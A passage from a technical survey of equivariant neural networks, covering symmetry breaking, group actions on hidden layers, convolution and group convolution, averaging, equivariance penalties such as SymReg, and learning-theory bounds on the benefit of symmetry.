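The trivial action, which leaves every embedding unchanged, is linear, preserves distances and needs no computation. It is the right choice for a classifier's final output when orientation doesn't affect the label. At a hidden layer it discards the object's pose, which no later layer can recover, so the network can't outline people in a rotated photograph or predict the direction of a force.

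An action that keeps pose can still lose information about symmetric inputs. If f is equivariant, any transformation g that leaves the input unchanged also leaves the output unchanged, because gx = x implies g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x). An equivariant network therefore cannot turn a perfectly four-fold symmetric 0 into a 1, which has only two-fold symmetry. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, trace this rule to the physicist Pierre Curie, who wrote in 1894 that the symmetries of causes appear in their effects.

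Equivariance also constrains the embeddings of nearly symmetric inputs. If f is equivariant and never stretches distances by more than a factor k, then g f(x) and f(x) are at most k times as far apart as gx and x. A continuous equivariant network can therefore map a nearly symmetric input to a clearly asymmetric embedding only if it is very sensitive to small differences between inputs.

When a finite group acts linearly and faithfully on continuous data that have a density, exactly symmetric inputs have probability zero, but Kaba and Ravanbakhsh give three reasons why symmetric inputs still matter. Graphs and other discrete data can be symmetric with positive probability, physical systems often favour symmetric states, and ReLUs set many hidden values to exactly zero, which can make hidden vectors symmetric even when the inputs are not. In a graph where a symmetry exchanges two nodes, an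 equivariant network gives both nodes equivalent embeddings, so a model that predicts links from these embeddings cannot connect one and leave out the other.

Their remedy is relaxed equivariance, which requires f(gx) = g′ f(x), where g′ may differ from g by a transformation that leaves x unchanged. For an input with no symmetry, this is ordinary equivariance. For a symmetric input, the network may output any one of several equally good answers. The paper derives linear layers with this property but reports no experiments.

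### Hidden features in exactly equivariant networks

If these arguments are right, networks with the same symmetry guarantee should perform differently when their hidden actions differ. Weiler and Cesa (2019) provide early evidence in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*. They trained 57 image classifiers, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, on 12,000 handwritten digits, in versions with and without random rotations and reflections. They used data augmentation for all models, so the ordinary network also saw transformed digits. The table gives test errors on digits that were both rotated and reflected.

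| Built-in group | Hidden features | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary convolutional network | 5.53 |
| All rotations and reflections | Scalars only | 5.46 |
| All rotations and reflections | Irreducible blocks up to frequency 1 | 3.31 |
| All rotations and reflections | The same blocks in different coordinates | 2.72 |
| All rotations and reflections | Blocks up to frequency 3, in those coordinates, with gates | 1.96 |
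| 16 rotations and their reflections | Regular representation | 1.62 |

Every network except the ordinary one gives an invariant prediction, apart from errors caused by the pixel grid. The scalar network, whose hidden vectors transform trivially at each location, barely outperformed the ordinary network. Its filters can depend only on the distance from their centre, so a single filter can't distinguish a horizontal edge from a vertical one. On digits that were rotated but not reflected, it did much worse than the ordinary network, with an error of 5.21% against 2.87%, although part of the gap may come from its reflection invariance, which wasn't needed there.

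The most informative comparison is between the two middle rows, with errors of 3.31% and 2.72%. Both networks use the same irreducible blocks in the same proportions, and a change of coordinates converts one set of features into the other. This change doesn't affect the convolutions, but it does affect the nonlinear layers because they act on particular coordinates. Two actions that are equivalent in representation theory can therefore give different networks.

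The gates in the fifth row are learned factors between 0 and 1 that scale each feature. They account for much of the improvement there, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the action from that of its nonlinearity. The regular representation has the advantage that it only permutes coordinates, so it is compatible with any function applied to each coordinate separately. Finer distinctions between actions sometimes made no difference. For 16 rotations without reflections, a mixture of regular features and smaller permutation features had an error of 0.86% on rotated digits, against 0.82% for purely regular features, which is within the variation between runs. Designers of molecular force fields face a similar choice when they decide how many higher-order features to include.

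### Actions inside trained networks

An unconstrained network can also become equivariant through training, in which case nobody has chosen the actions on its hidden layers. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved that under one main assumption, every hidden layer of such a network is also equivariant. The assumption, called identifiability, is that any two weight settings that compute the same function differ only by symmetries of the hidden layers, such as reordering the neurons. They first set aside neurons that contribute nothing to the output, which handles networks like Bökman and Kahl's example, where the second layer multiplies everything by zero.

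The proof treats rotations of the data as changes to the weights. Rotating the input is equivalent to changing the first layer's weights, and rotating the output back is equivalent to changing the last layer's. Because the network is equivariant, making both changes leaves its function unchanged. By identifiability, the old and new weights can then differ only by a symmetry of each hidden layer. Each rotation therefore corresponds to one symmetry of each hidden layer, and together these symmetries form a group action.

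This result restricts the star much more than the corollary about injective maps does. In a tanh network, the hidden actions can only permute neurons and flip their signs, so they can't be arbitrary lookup tables. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for tanh and some other smooth activation functions, but it is an open problem for deep ReLU networks. The theorem doesn't cover skip connections, which most modern networks use, and it doesn't determine which permutations will appear or which would be best for the task.

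Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images behaved as the theorem suggests. Halfway through training, Shahverdi and colleagues added a penalty for violating mirror symmetry. In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters were mirror-symmetric or had a partner that was their mirror image, sometimes with the sign reversed, so mirroring an image swaps neurons and flips signs. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, many filters instead had a negated copy, which lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through the nonlinearity unchanged. This kind of degeneracy makes identifiability hard to prove for such networks.

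*Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (Ali, Liò and Vicary, 2025) argues that, for finite groups, the linear action an approximately equivariant encoder ends up with is the regular representation. Its theorem extends the argument about four independent codes to approximate equivariance. Suppose the encoder satisfies the equivariance equation up to an error ε, and the embeddings of one input's |G| transformed copies are linearly independent. Then some subspace carries an action that differs from a regular representation by at most ε√|G|/σ, where σ measures how far the embeddings are from being linearly dependent. With four transformations, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2.

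They also proved that, for smooth enough networks trained by gradient descent, the embeddings of an orbit are linearly independent with probability one unless the architecture makes this impossible. But linearly independent embeddings always admit a linear group action, and even a random encoder produces them. Finding a regular representation on one orbit is therefore weak evidence of learning. A small error when one set of matrices is fitted to the whole dataset is stronger evidence.

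Ali and colleagues let networks learn such matrices, using loss terms that pushed the matrices to obey the group's rules. On CIFAR-10 with quarter turns and a 16-dimensional embedding, three of five runs ended with exactly four copies of each irreducible block, that is, four copies of the regular representation, and the other two came close. In a separate test, a penalty that trained an encoder to ignore quarter turns reduced the information about pose but did not remove it. A linear classifier could still recover a digit's orientation 60.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

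They then fixed the action in advance and penalised departures from it. One task was to classify pairs of digits that had each undergone one of the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Accuracy was 80.0% for an ordinary network, 81.9% with the trivial action as the target, 83.8% with the smaller "defining" action and 86.8% with the regular representation. All four networks had about 30,000 parameters. With only quarter turns, the trivial target did worse than no penalty (87.4% against 90.7%), while the regular representation reached 91.5%. Each figure is a mean over three runs, and the smaller gaps are uncertain.

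Choosing the right action on the embedding doesn't help if the group is wrong for the task. On medical scans of organs, where orientation carries information about the label, the regular representation was again the best of the three targets, but it reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for an ordinary network without augmentation.

### Comparing embeddings under an action

Even when the action is well chosen, treating the embeddings as ordinary vectors can mislead. The lists for north and east, (0, 5, 1, 7) and (5, 1, 7, 0), describe one ring in two orientations, yet they are about 11.2 apart. A different ring, whose list for north is (0, 5, 1, 8), is at distance 1 from the first list. A clustering algorithm that used plain distances would group the two different rings and separate the two views of the same ring.

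Taking the smallest distance over all four shifts corrects this. The action must preserve distances, since otherwise the result could depend on which of the two vectors the group moves. Another option is to apply an invariant function to each embedding before comparing them, but then the choice of function matters as much as the choice of action. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with sorting. When the group contains every reordering of the coordinates, sorting loses nothing, and the distance between two sorted vectors equals the smallest distance over all reorderings. For the rings, the group contains only the four shifts, so sorting would give the same result for two different rings, one with codes 0, 5, 1, 7 and the other with codes 0, 1, 5, 7.

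For actions without such a convenient function, they proposed random invariant projections, which kept much of the information in a rotation-equivariant image classifier. They found similar ambiguities in ordinary networks trained with augmentation.

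## How architectures and loss terms impose a symmetry

After choosing a group and its actions, a designer still has to make the network equivariant under them. The simplest equivariant architecture is for signals on a ring, where equivariance restricts each layer's matrix to a convolution.

### From cyclic shifts to convolution

Let x be a list of d numbers, x(0) to x(d − 1), arranged in a ring. Let T be the shift that moves every number one place along and the last number to the front. A linear layer multiplies x by a matrix W with d² entries. The layer is equivariant to the shift if WT = TW, meaning that shifting and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying and then shifting.

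*Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) finds the matrices that qualify by comparing entries. The shift moves x(n) to place n + 1, so row m of WTx is the sum over n of W(m, n + 1) x(n). Row m of TWx is whatever Wx had in row m − 1, which is the sum over n of W(m − 1, n) x(n). The two agree for every signal only if

W(m, n + 1) = W(m − 1, n),

with indices wrapping round the ring. One step down and one step to the right therefore never changes an entry, so W(m, n) depends only on the difference m − n. Writing it as w(m − n), the layer computes

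y(m) = Σₙ w(m − n) x(n).

This operation is a circular convolution with the filter w. Its matrix is a circulant, which has d free numbers instead of d². Conversely, every circulant commutes with the shift, as *Discovering Transforms* (2018) shows.

*RotaTouille* (2025) gives a shorter derivation of the same result. It starts with the layer's response, w, to a single pulse (1, 0, 0, …). Every signal is a weighted sum of shifted pulses, and an equivariant linear layer maps a shifted pulse to w shifted by the same amount. Therefore w determines the whole layer.

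For example, the filter (1, −1, 0, 0) subtracts from each number the one before it. It changes (0, 5, 1, 7) to (−7, 5, −4, 6). The shifted list (7, 0, 5, 1) becomes (6, −7, 5, −4), which is the first output shifted by one place.

The same four weights can also be described by how they act on the irreducible blocks. A circulant multiplies the sum of the list by w(0) + w(1) + w(2) + w(3) and the alternating sum by w(0) − w(1) + w(2) − w(3). It rotates and scales the arrow (a − c, b − d) using the two numbers w(0) − w(2) and w(1) − w(3). That makes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 free numbers, and the blocks do not mix. For longer rings, the blocks are the frequencies of the Fourier transform.

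Geometric Deep Learning's *Grids*, a chapter of an online textbook, attributes the small filters in image networks to an assumption separate from shift equivariance, that useful patterns are local. With shift equivariance alone, a filter for a signal of 1,000 numbers can still have 1,000 weights. Limiting the filter to width three reduces the count to 3, whatever the length of the signal.

For the whole network to be equivariant, the steps between its convolutions must be too. Any offset, and any function such as the ReLU, must be the same at every position. Even then, shift equivariance can be inexact because real images have edges instead of wrapping round. A layer that keeps only every second output is equivariant to shifts by two pixels but not by one. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* adds that, on a pixel grid, nonlinear layers can create detail too fine for the grid, which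 breaks equivariance to transformations that don't map pixels onto pixels.

### Group convolution and steerable layers

Convolution compares a signal with shifted copies of one filter. Group convolution uses copies transformed by every element of a larger group. If x(u) is the image at pixel u and θ is the filter, the output has one number for each group element g:

out(g) = Σᵤ x(u) θ(g⁻¹u).

If h transforms the image, its value at u becomes x(h⁻¹u). Substituting v = h⁻¹u in the sum gives Σᵥ x(v) θ(g⁻¹hv), which is the original output at h⁻¹g. The transformation only permutes the outputs, so they transform under the regular representation.

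To make a layer equivariant to shifts and quarter turns, a program can rotate one filter into four versions and run an ordinary convolution with each. If the original filter responds to edges that are brighter at the top, the other three respond to edges that are brighter at the right, the bottom and the left. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates the contents of each output map and moves them to the next map. The layer has the weights of one filter but must store four output maps.

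Geometric Deep Learning's *Group Convolution on Homogeneous Spaces* gives two examples of group convolution. In medical scans, the method applies each three-dimensional filter in 24 rotated copies. In DNA, the sequence ACCCTGG describes the same stretch of the molecule as CCAGGGT, read from the other strand, so each filter needs only two copies. The method is impractical for large groups because it stores a number for every group element, and a graph with 10 nodes has 3,628,800 reorderings.

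Steerable layers avoid this by letting features transform by small matrices. The designer chooses which features are invariant numbers, which are arrows, and so on. Each linear layer must satisfy Wg = gW, where g acts by one matrix on the incoming features and possibly by another on the outgoing ones. A matrix that takes arrows to arrows and commutes with every rotation of the plane has rows (p, −q) and (q, p), which leaves two free weights instead of four. No nonzero matrix that satisfies the condition takes an invariant number to an arrow, because the arrow would have to stay unchanged under every rotation. In a convolutional network, the same condition links the filter's values at positions that a rotation maps to each other.

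Nonlinear steps face a similar restriction. *RotaTouille* treats a 2D vector as a complex number z and proves that a function a is equivariant to all rotations exactly when a(z) = k(|z|) z for some complex-valued function k. The function can scale and rotate the vector by amounts that depend only on its length. Steerable networks therefore often multiply the whole vector by an invariant gate instead of applying a ReLU to each coordinate.

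### Averaging and canonicalisation

A designer can also leave the inner network unrestricted and add an exact symmetry around it. Given any network f and a finite group that acts linearly on the outputs, define its group average as

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f(gx).

A network f can be made equivariant to a finite group G by averaging: f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} g⁻¹f(gx). The network runs on every transformed copy of the input, and the transformation is undone on each output before taking the mean. Replacing x by hx and writing k = gh gives g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, so f̄(hx) = h f̄(x), which is equivariance. This takes |G| runs of the network per input. For continuous groups, an integral replaces the sum, and a program can usually only approximate it by sampling.

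Canonicalisation needs one run. A rule c picks a transformation c(x) that brings x to a standard pose, the network φ processes the result, and the inverse transformation restores the original pose:

f(x) = c(x)⁻¹ φ(c(x) x).

If the rule brings x and hx to the same standard pose, f is equivariant. For lists of four numbers under shifts, the rule might shift the list until its largest entry comes first. Every shifted version of (0, 5, 1, 7) then becomes (7, 0, 5, 1). But similar inputs can have very different standard poses. The lists (0, 7, 1, 6.99) and (0, 6.99, 1, 7) are almost identical but become (7, 1, 6.99, 0) and (7, 0, 6.99, 1), so the output may jump between them. The rule also needs a tie-break when two entries are equally large, and for a list such as (3, 1, 3, 1) no tie-break respects the symmetry.

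Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024) note in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* that such methods often need an additional network or an averaging step, whereas their own method changes only the training.

### Splitting a function into its average and a remainder

The group average is also useful for analysis. Any function f is the sum of its average f̄, which is equivariant, and a remainder r = f − f̄. The remainder averages to zero because averaging f̄ again doesn't change it.

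Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that the two parts are orthogonal under two conditions. The group must act on the outputs without changing their inner products, and transformed inputs must be as likely as the originals. Let s be any equivariant function. Because of the second condition, replacing x by gx doesn't change the mean of s(x) · r(x). Since s(gx) = g s(x), the replacement gives the mean of g s(x) · r(gx), which equals the mean of s(x) · g⁻¹r(gx). Averaging over g turns the last factor into the group average of r, which is zero. So

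mean of |f|² = mean of |f̄|² + mean of |r|²,

and f̄ is the equivariant function closest to f.

Suppose the group swaps the two coordinates of a vector, and f multiplies the vector by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (5, 7). Averaging f over the group gives the circulant matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), and leaves a remainder with rows (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The squared entries of the original matrix sum to 84, which is 68 from the average plus 16 from the remainder. For cyclic shifts of a longer vector, averaging replaces each entry with the mean of its wrap-around diagonal.

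The second condition often fails. Handwritten digits, for example, are mostly upright, so a rotated digit is less likely than the original. The split still exists, but its parts need not be orthogonal.

### Penalising equivariance error at the output

One kind of symmetry regularisation applies when the designer knows how the group acts on both inputs and outputs. The program samples a transformation g, runs the network on x and on gx, and penalises the squared difference between f(gx) and g f(x). The equivariant part of f cancels, which leaves r(gx) − g r(x). Under the two conditions above, the mean over all inputs and transformations is

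mean of |f(gx) − g f(x)|² = 2 × mean of |r(x)|².

The cross term disappears because the remainder averages to zero, so the penalty shrinks the remainder and does not affect the average. In the matrix example, with independent inputs of unit variance, the squared error is 0 for the identity and 64 for the swap. Its mean is 32, twice the remainder's squared size of 16. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* bounds the error for the worst transformation instead of the mean error. Without squaring, this worst error lies between one and two times the size of the remainder. The matrix reaches the upper limit, with a worst error of 8 and a remainder of size 4.

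Elhag and colleagues compare the prediction with the transformed label instead. Their loss is

α × loss on (x, y) + β × loss on (gx, gy),

with a freshly sampled g for each example at every training step. Data augmentation is the case α = 0 and β = 1. The ratio of β to α controls how strongly training favours symmetry, and it can be constant or follow an algorithm that balances the gradients of the two terms.

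The group average shows what the second term does. If the loss is squared error, its mean over all transformations of one example is

|f̄(x) − y|² + mean over g of |r(gx)|².

Augmentation therefore fits the average to the label and penalises the remainder along the example's orbit. A penalty that compares two predictions only penalises the remainder. It needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled data. But a network that always outputs zero incurs no penalty, so this term is useful only alongside a loss that rewards correct answers.

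Elhag and colleagues propose two ways to measure the error afterwards, each using 100 sampled transformations. The first averages the size of the difference between f(gx) and g f(x). The second averages f(gx) and g f(x) separately over the group and compares the two averages, so it can miss a complete failure of equivariance. For example, the map that reflects an arrow, sending (u, v) to (u, −v), is not equivariant under rotations of the plane, because rotating and reflecting in different orders gives different arrows. Both averages are zero over all rotations, so the second measure gives zero error, while the first gives about 1.27 times the arrow's length. The two measures behaved similarly in the paper's experiments, but the first is safer.

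An equivariance penalty can also work inside a network if the designer specifies how the group acts there. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies such a penalty to intermediate feature maps, using the known geometric transformation between two views of an image. Another option is to penalise the non-equivariant part of each layer's weight matrix. Elesedy and Zaidi suggested this in 2021, and *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* does it for whole networks.

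### Keeping the embedding injective and simplifying its action

SymReg, the method of Shakerinava and colleagues, is for cases where the designer doesn't know how the group acts on the inputs and has no target for the embedding of gx. Any injective f is equivariant under the action it induces on the embeddings, so SymReg uses one loss term to keep f injective and another to make the induced action simple.

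If an output penalty stays above zero after training, the network is not equivariant under the prescribed action. An injective network with a positive SymReg penalty is still equivariant, but under a more complicated action than the designer wanted.

For the first part, the paper lists several losses that grow as two embeddings approach each other. Its experiments use the logarithmic barrier, −log |f(x) − f(x′)|, which becomes infinite if two different inputs share an embedding.

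The second part uses quantities that the desired group leaves unchanged. The data consist of pairs of pairs. An unknown transformation g moves x to x_t, and the same g moves x′ to x′_t. Writing z for the embedding of x, and similarly for the others, the losses penalise changes in the following quantities:

| Desired group on the embedding | Quantity before | Quantity after |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (rotations, reflections, translations) | distance between z and z′ | distance between z_t and z′_t |
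| Orthogonal (rotations and reflections about the origin) | inner product z · z′ | inner product z_t · z′_t |
| Conformal (angle-preserving) | angle formed by z, z′ and z″ | angle formed by z_t, z′_t and z″_t |

The angle loss needs three inputs that undergo the same transformation.

If transforming every input by g preserves the inner products between embeddings, then a single matrix R_g maps f(x) to f(gx) for every x. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Gupta, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) proves this by defining R_g to send each f(x) to f(gx) and extending it to weighted sums. The definition is consistent because the inner products determine the length of any weighted sum of embeddings, so a sum that is zero before the transformation is also zero afterwards. R_g preserves inner products, so it is a rotation or a reflection. The matrices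 also respect composition, since moving an input by h and then by g moves its embedding by R_h and then by R_g. The same argument works for distances after subtracting a reference point, because the distances among three points determine the inner products of the differences.

These losses therefore avoid the weakness of fitting a separate matrix for each image. Gupta and colleagues also contrast their loss with methods that train a second network to predict the embedding of a transformed input. Such a network can represent any action, and its prediction for a combined transformation need not match the result of predicting the two transformations one after the other.

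### The losses on four points

For the four compass points with codes 0, 5, 1 and 7, the distances between neighbours are 5, 4, 6 and 7, and the two diagonals are 1 and 2. A quarter turn moves each pair of neighbours to the next pair and swaps the diagonals, so the distance loss compares 5 with 4, 4 with 6, 6 with 7, 7 with 5, 1 with 2 and 2 with 1. The squared differences sum to 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 12.

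Zero loss means equal sides and equal diagonals, so in the plane the four codes form a square unless some of them coincide. If north and south have different codes, east and west are each equally far from both, so they lie on the perpendicular bisector of the segment between north and south. East and west can't coincide, because the diagonals are equal, so they lie on opposite sides of the segment at equal distances, and the four codes form a square. If north and south share a code, then east and west share one too, and the embedding has either two points or one.

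Any action of the quarter turns permits only these three patterns of merging. The barrier excludes the two in which points merge, leaving squares. On a line, no arrangement satisfies both terms, so training can only reach a compromise between them.

The square can have any size and position, but the inner-product loss also fixes its centre at the origin. The angle loss allows each turn to scale the code by a factor k, but four turns must restore the original, so k = 1 and the result is again a square. Shakerinava and colleagues include inversion in a sphere among the angle-preserving transformations. Inversion preserves the angles at which curves cross, but not the angles of a triangle whose corners it moves, so the angle loss permits only rotation, reflection, translation and scaling.

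None of these losses determines which irreducible blocks the embedding contains, since the square and the four-entry lists both have zero distance loss.

The barrier's strength also matters. Shrinking an embedding tenfold divides the squared distance loss by 100, so without a barrier the embedding tends to collapse. With the barrier, a square can keep lowering its total loss by growing. Shakerinava and colleagues also used a small penalty on large weights, which limits this growth. They gave the barrier a coefficient of 1 in most experiments and 0.0000001 in the angle experiment, where shrinking doesn't reduce the loss. Gupta and colleagues kept all embeddings on a sphere, so they can't grow, and prevented collapse with a term that spreads the embeddings out. They also added a term that favours small rotations.

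### Where the pairs come from

SymReg can be applied without knowing the transformation, but it requires two inputs that underwent the same one. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting in an environment, often supplies such pairs. The program records the state before and after each action and groups the records by action. In the pendulum experiment, each training batch contained 64 observations and the result of applying three random pushes to each. The loss compared all pairwise distances before and after a push, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of observations.

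The method assumes that one action always causes the same transformation. This fails for a robot whose forward command moves it in open space but not against a wall. Transformations without an inverse, such as cropping, cause a different problem. If cropping makes two different images identical, their embeddings coincide after the crop, but a rotation maps two embeddings to the same point only if they were already equal. The distance loss therefore pushes the embeddings of the original images together, while the barrier pushes them apart.

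The preprint includes a version for finite groups that doesn't need matched pairs. For two inputs, the loss takes the group element that brings one embedding closest to the other and penalises the remaining gap. Zero loss doesn't guarantee equivariance. Any placement of the four compass points on the corners of a square gives zero loss, because some rotation takes any corner to any other. But if north is placed next to south, a quarter turn of the compass points doesn't correspond to a rotation of the square. The distance loss rules out such placements because it requires one transformation to fit all pairs.

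The method extends to other groups through invariant polynomials, whose values don't change when the group acts on the coordinates. For the group that swaps two coordinates, these include their sum and product. Shakerinava and colleagues also propose the simpler choice of using the distance loss with a large embedding whatever the true group is, as they did with 16 dimensions for the rotating chair. When a program can perform some transformations separately, such as moving one limb, they give each its own block of the embedding, which must change simply under that transformation and stay constant under the others.

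The term "symmetry regularisation" is older than this method. *Symmetry Regularization* (Anselmi, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2017) used it for a penalty on a layer's weights. If the weight vectors form an orbit of some vector, the columns of their Gram matrix are permutations of one another. For cyclic shifts, the matrix is circulant. The penalty pushes the weights towards a Gram matrix with permuted columns. It does not need the group to be specified, but it assumes that the training set contains complete orbits.

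### What each method requires and guarantees

The table compares an equivariant architecture with the two kinds of symmetry regularisation. Data augmentation resembles an output penalty in most respects.

| | Equivariant architecture | Output penalty | SymReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariance | Exact, apart from grid effects | Approximate | Exact for some action if f is injective, but the action is only roughly simple |
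| Inputs covered | All | Mainly training inputs and their transformed copies | Mainly training inputs and their transformed copies |
| Action on the inputs | Known, usually linear | Known, possibly nonlinear | Possibly unknown and nonlinear |
| Transformation between paired inputs | No pairs needed | Known, since the program samples it | Unknown, but two pairs must share it |
| Extra computation | In training and in use | In training only | In training only |
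| If the symmetry is false | Some error remains even with unlimited data | The error depends on the penalty's weight | The embedding keeps the information, but its geometry may be poor |

An equivariant architecture is equivariant whatever its weights, so the symmetry holds before training and on all inputs, including images unlike any in the training set. A penalty controls only the average equivariance error on the training data, and the error can be large elsewhere. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) raises this objection to some approximate methods. It instead restricts the weights by a projection of adjustable strength and proves a bound on the equivariance error, while leaving the model some flexibility.

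*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) adds an unconstrained linear term to each equivariant layer during training, controls the term's size on a schedule and removes it at the end. The final model is exactly equivariant and has the same number of weights as the original architecture.

How much computation each approach needs depends on whether the network is being trained or used. Elhag and colleagues found that ordinary transformers trained with their loss were up to 10 times faster in use and 2.5 times faster in training than equivariant baselines. But those baselines were computationally heavy architectures for three-dimensional data, and a convolution needs less computation than the full matrix it replaces. Adding an output penalty also slows a network's training. In a test on CT scans in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation*,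 a sampled penalty roughly halved one network's training speed and doubled its memory use from 11 to 22 gigabytes, but did not change its speed in use.

The split into average and remainder also shows what happens when the symmetry is false, so that the true function has a remainder of its own. Suppose that data are unlimited and satisfy the two conditions above. A sufficiently flexible equivariant architecture then learns the average and none of the remainder. Under squared error, a network trained with an output penalty of weight λ learns a fraction 1/(1 + 2λ) of the remainder. With λ = 0.5, it learns half, and its error is a quarter of the architecture's. The error approaches zero as λ does. Augmentation that replaces every example with a randomly transformed copy has no such weight to adjust, and it leads to the same average as the architecture. Elhag and colleagues' mixture, with α =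 β, learns half of the remainder.

SymReg requires the embedding to change in a simple way when the input changes, but it doesn't require any label to stay the same. An injective embedding maps a 6 and its upside-down copy to different points, so a classifier can label one a 6 and the other a 9. An architecture invariant to rotation must give both the same label.

Building in an approximate symmetry can still be worthwhile when data are scarce. TacticAI, a system for analysing football corner kicks developed with Liverpool FC, had only 9,693 training examples. Its layers are equivariant to reflections of the pitch, which exchange the four corners. The symmetry is only approximate because many players who take corners prefer one foot. *Geometric Deep Learning* argues that the gain in data efficiency may outweigh this inaccuracy. When the symmetry is badly wrong, building it in can greatly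 reduce accuracy. On the medical scans of organs, networks with built-in rotation equivariance reached 60.7% accuracy, about 31 points below an ordinary convolutional network. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* suggests that the built-in symmetry prevented the networks from telling left from right.

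## What learning theory proves about generalisation

The split of a function into its group average f̄ and a remainder r also measures what a model loses by not being symmetric. Elesedy and Zaidi assume that the true function is equivariant, that the group leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and that the labels carry independent noise with mean zero. Under squared error, any predictor f then satisfies

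test error of f − test error of f̄ = mean of |r|².

Apart from noise, the error of f is the error of f̄ plus the remainder r. The error of f̄ is equivariant, so it is orthogonal to r, and their expected squares add. Under these assumptions, averaging a predictor over the group therefore never increases its expected squared error, and reduces it unless r is zero. The argument doesn't depend on how f was trained, so it also justifies averaging a trained network's predictions over transformed copies of each input.

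Earlier theory had mostly compared upper bounds on worst-case error. Elesedy and Zaidi object that a smaller bound for equivariant models proves little, because ordinary training might find a nearly symmetric function anyway on most problems. Calculating the exact difference in error avoids this objection, but it still requires working out how large r is after training.

### The exact gap for linear models

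Elesedy and Zaidi calculated it for least squares. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, the target is a linear equivariant map to k outputs, and the noise on each output has variance σ². With n examples and n > d + 1, the expected gap is

σ² (dk − s) / (n − d − 1),

where s is the number of free weights in an equivariant map. For shifts of a ring of 12 numbers, dk is 144 and s is 12. With σ = 0.5, the gap is 0.38 at 100 examples and 0.033 at 1,000. The least-squares fit has an expected excess error (the error beyond the unavoidable noise) of σ²dk/(n − d − 1), so averaging removes 132/144 of it. The remaining twelfth matches the twelve shifts in the group.

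The reduction in excess error doesn't always match the group's size. Suppose a linear model predicts one number from twelve, and the group flips the sign of the first input. The group has two elements, but an invariant model still has 11 of the 12 weights, so averaging removes a twelfth of the excess error instead of half. The group of all reorderings of the twelve inputs has 479,001,600 elements. An invariant model then has one weight, shared by all the inputs, so averaging removes eleven twelfths.

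With fewer than d − 1 examples, the gap is positive even without noise, because the data don't determine the map and the smallest solution that fits them need not be symmetric. When the number of examples n is close to d, the least-squares error becomes infinite, and so does the gap.

Chen and Zhu (2023) point out in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* that this analysis makes the model symmetric only after fitting. An equivariant architecture imposes the symmetry during fitting, which can work considerably better when data are scarce. A circulant matrix on the ring has 12 unknown weights, and each example supplies 12 equations, so a few examples are enough for a stable fit. Least squares is unstable near 12 examples, and averaging afterwards does not remove that instability. The formula therefore understates what a good equivariant fit can gain.

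### Why the injectivity proof does not conflict

The count s = 12 depends on how the designer chooses to make a shift act on the outputs. If the designer leaves that action unspecified, every invertible 12-by-12 matrix is equivariant under the action it induces. Almost all matrices are invertible, so practically all 144 weights stay free and the gap disappears.

The theorems in this section all assume that the actions on inputs and outputs are given and that the true function is equivariant under them. They therefore don't contradict the proof by Shakerinava and colleagues, which doesn't fix the output action.

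### Invariant kernels and the size of the group

A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity k(x, x′) to each training example. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the strict gap to this setting. The idea that invariance saves a factor of up to |G| in data is also easiest to see here. If k doesn't change when the same group element transforms both arguments, averaging k over transformations of one argument gives an invariant kernel. Fitting n examples with this kernel gives the same predictor as fitting all |G|n transformed copies with the original kernel, once the penalty on complicated functions is rescaled.

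The copies are not equivalent to |G|n independent examples, because each set of copies shares one noisy label. The factor also depends on how much detail the learner tries to fit. For example, functions on a circle built from waves of frequency up to M have 2M + 1 coefficients, but those invariant to quarter turns can use only frequencies divisible by four. This leaves 1 of 7 coefficients for M = 3, 3 of 9 for M = 4, and 51 of 201 for M = 100. The reduction in coefficients approaches a factor of four, the size of the group, only when many frequencies matter.

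### Bounds for partial and approximate symmetry

Real symmetries often hold only roughly, or only for some transformations. Petrache and Trivedi (2023) cover both cases in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*. For a class of models, they collect all the transformations that change no model's loss by more than ε at any point. This set need not be a group, because a rotation by 10 degrees may change the losses very little while a rotation by 90 degrees changes them a lot.

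They then bound the largest gap between test and training error for any model in the class. The bound includes a penalty of 2ε and a term that depends on the number of examples n times the size of the set. For a finite group and enough data, this term shrinks like one over the square root of that product, so having four transformations halves it, just as four times the data would. The bound also includes a term proportional to 1/√n that doesn't depend on the symmetry.

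Continuous groups can improve the rate at which the bound shrinks with more data. If the data fill d dimensions and the group has dimension m, the exponent in the bound improves from 1/d to 1/(d − m). Rotations in three-dimensional space have m = 3, so with d = 6, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data with the symmetry and 64 times as much without it. But with d = 1,000, both factors exceed 10^300, so the bound is uninformative for raw images.

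The bounds assume that a model's loss changes at a limited rate as its input changes, and that the transformations don't distort distances too much. They don't cover the group of all reorderings of a long list, because that group grows too fast with the list's length for the method to work.

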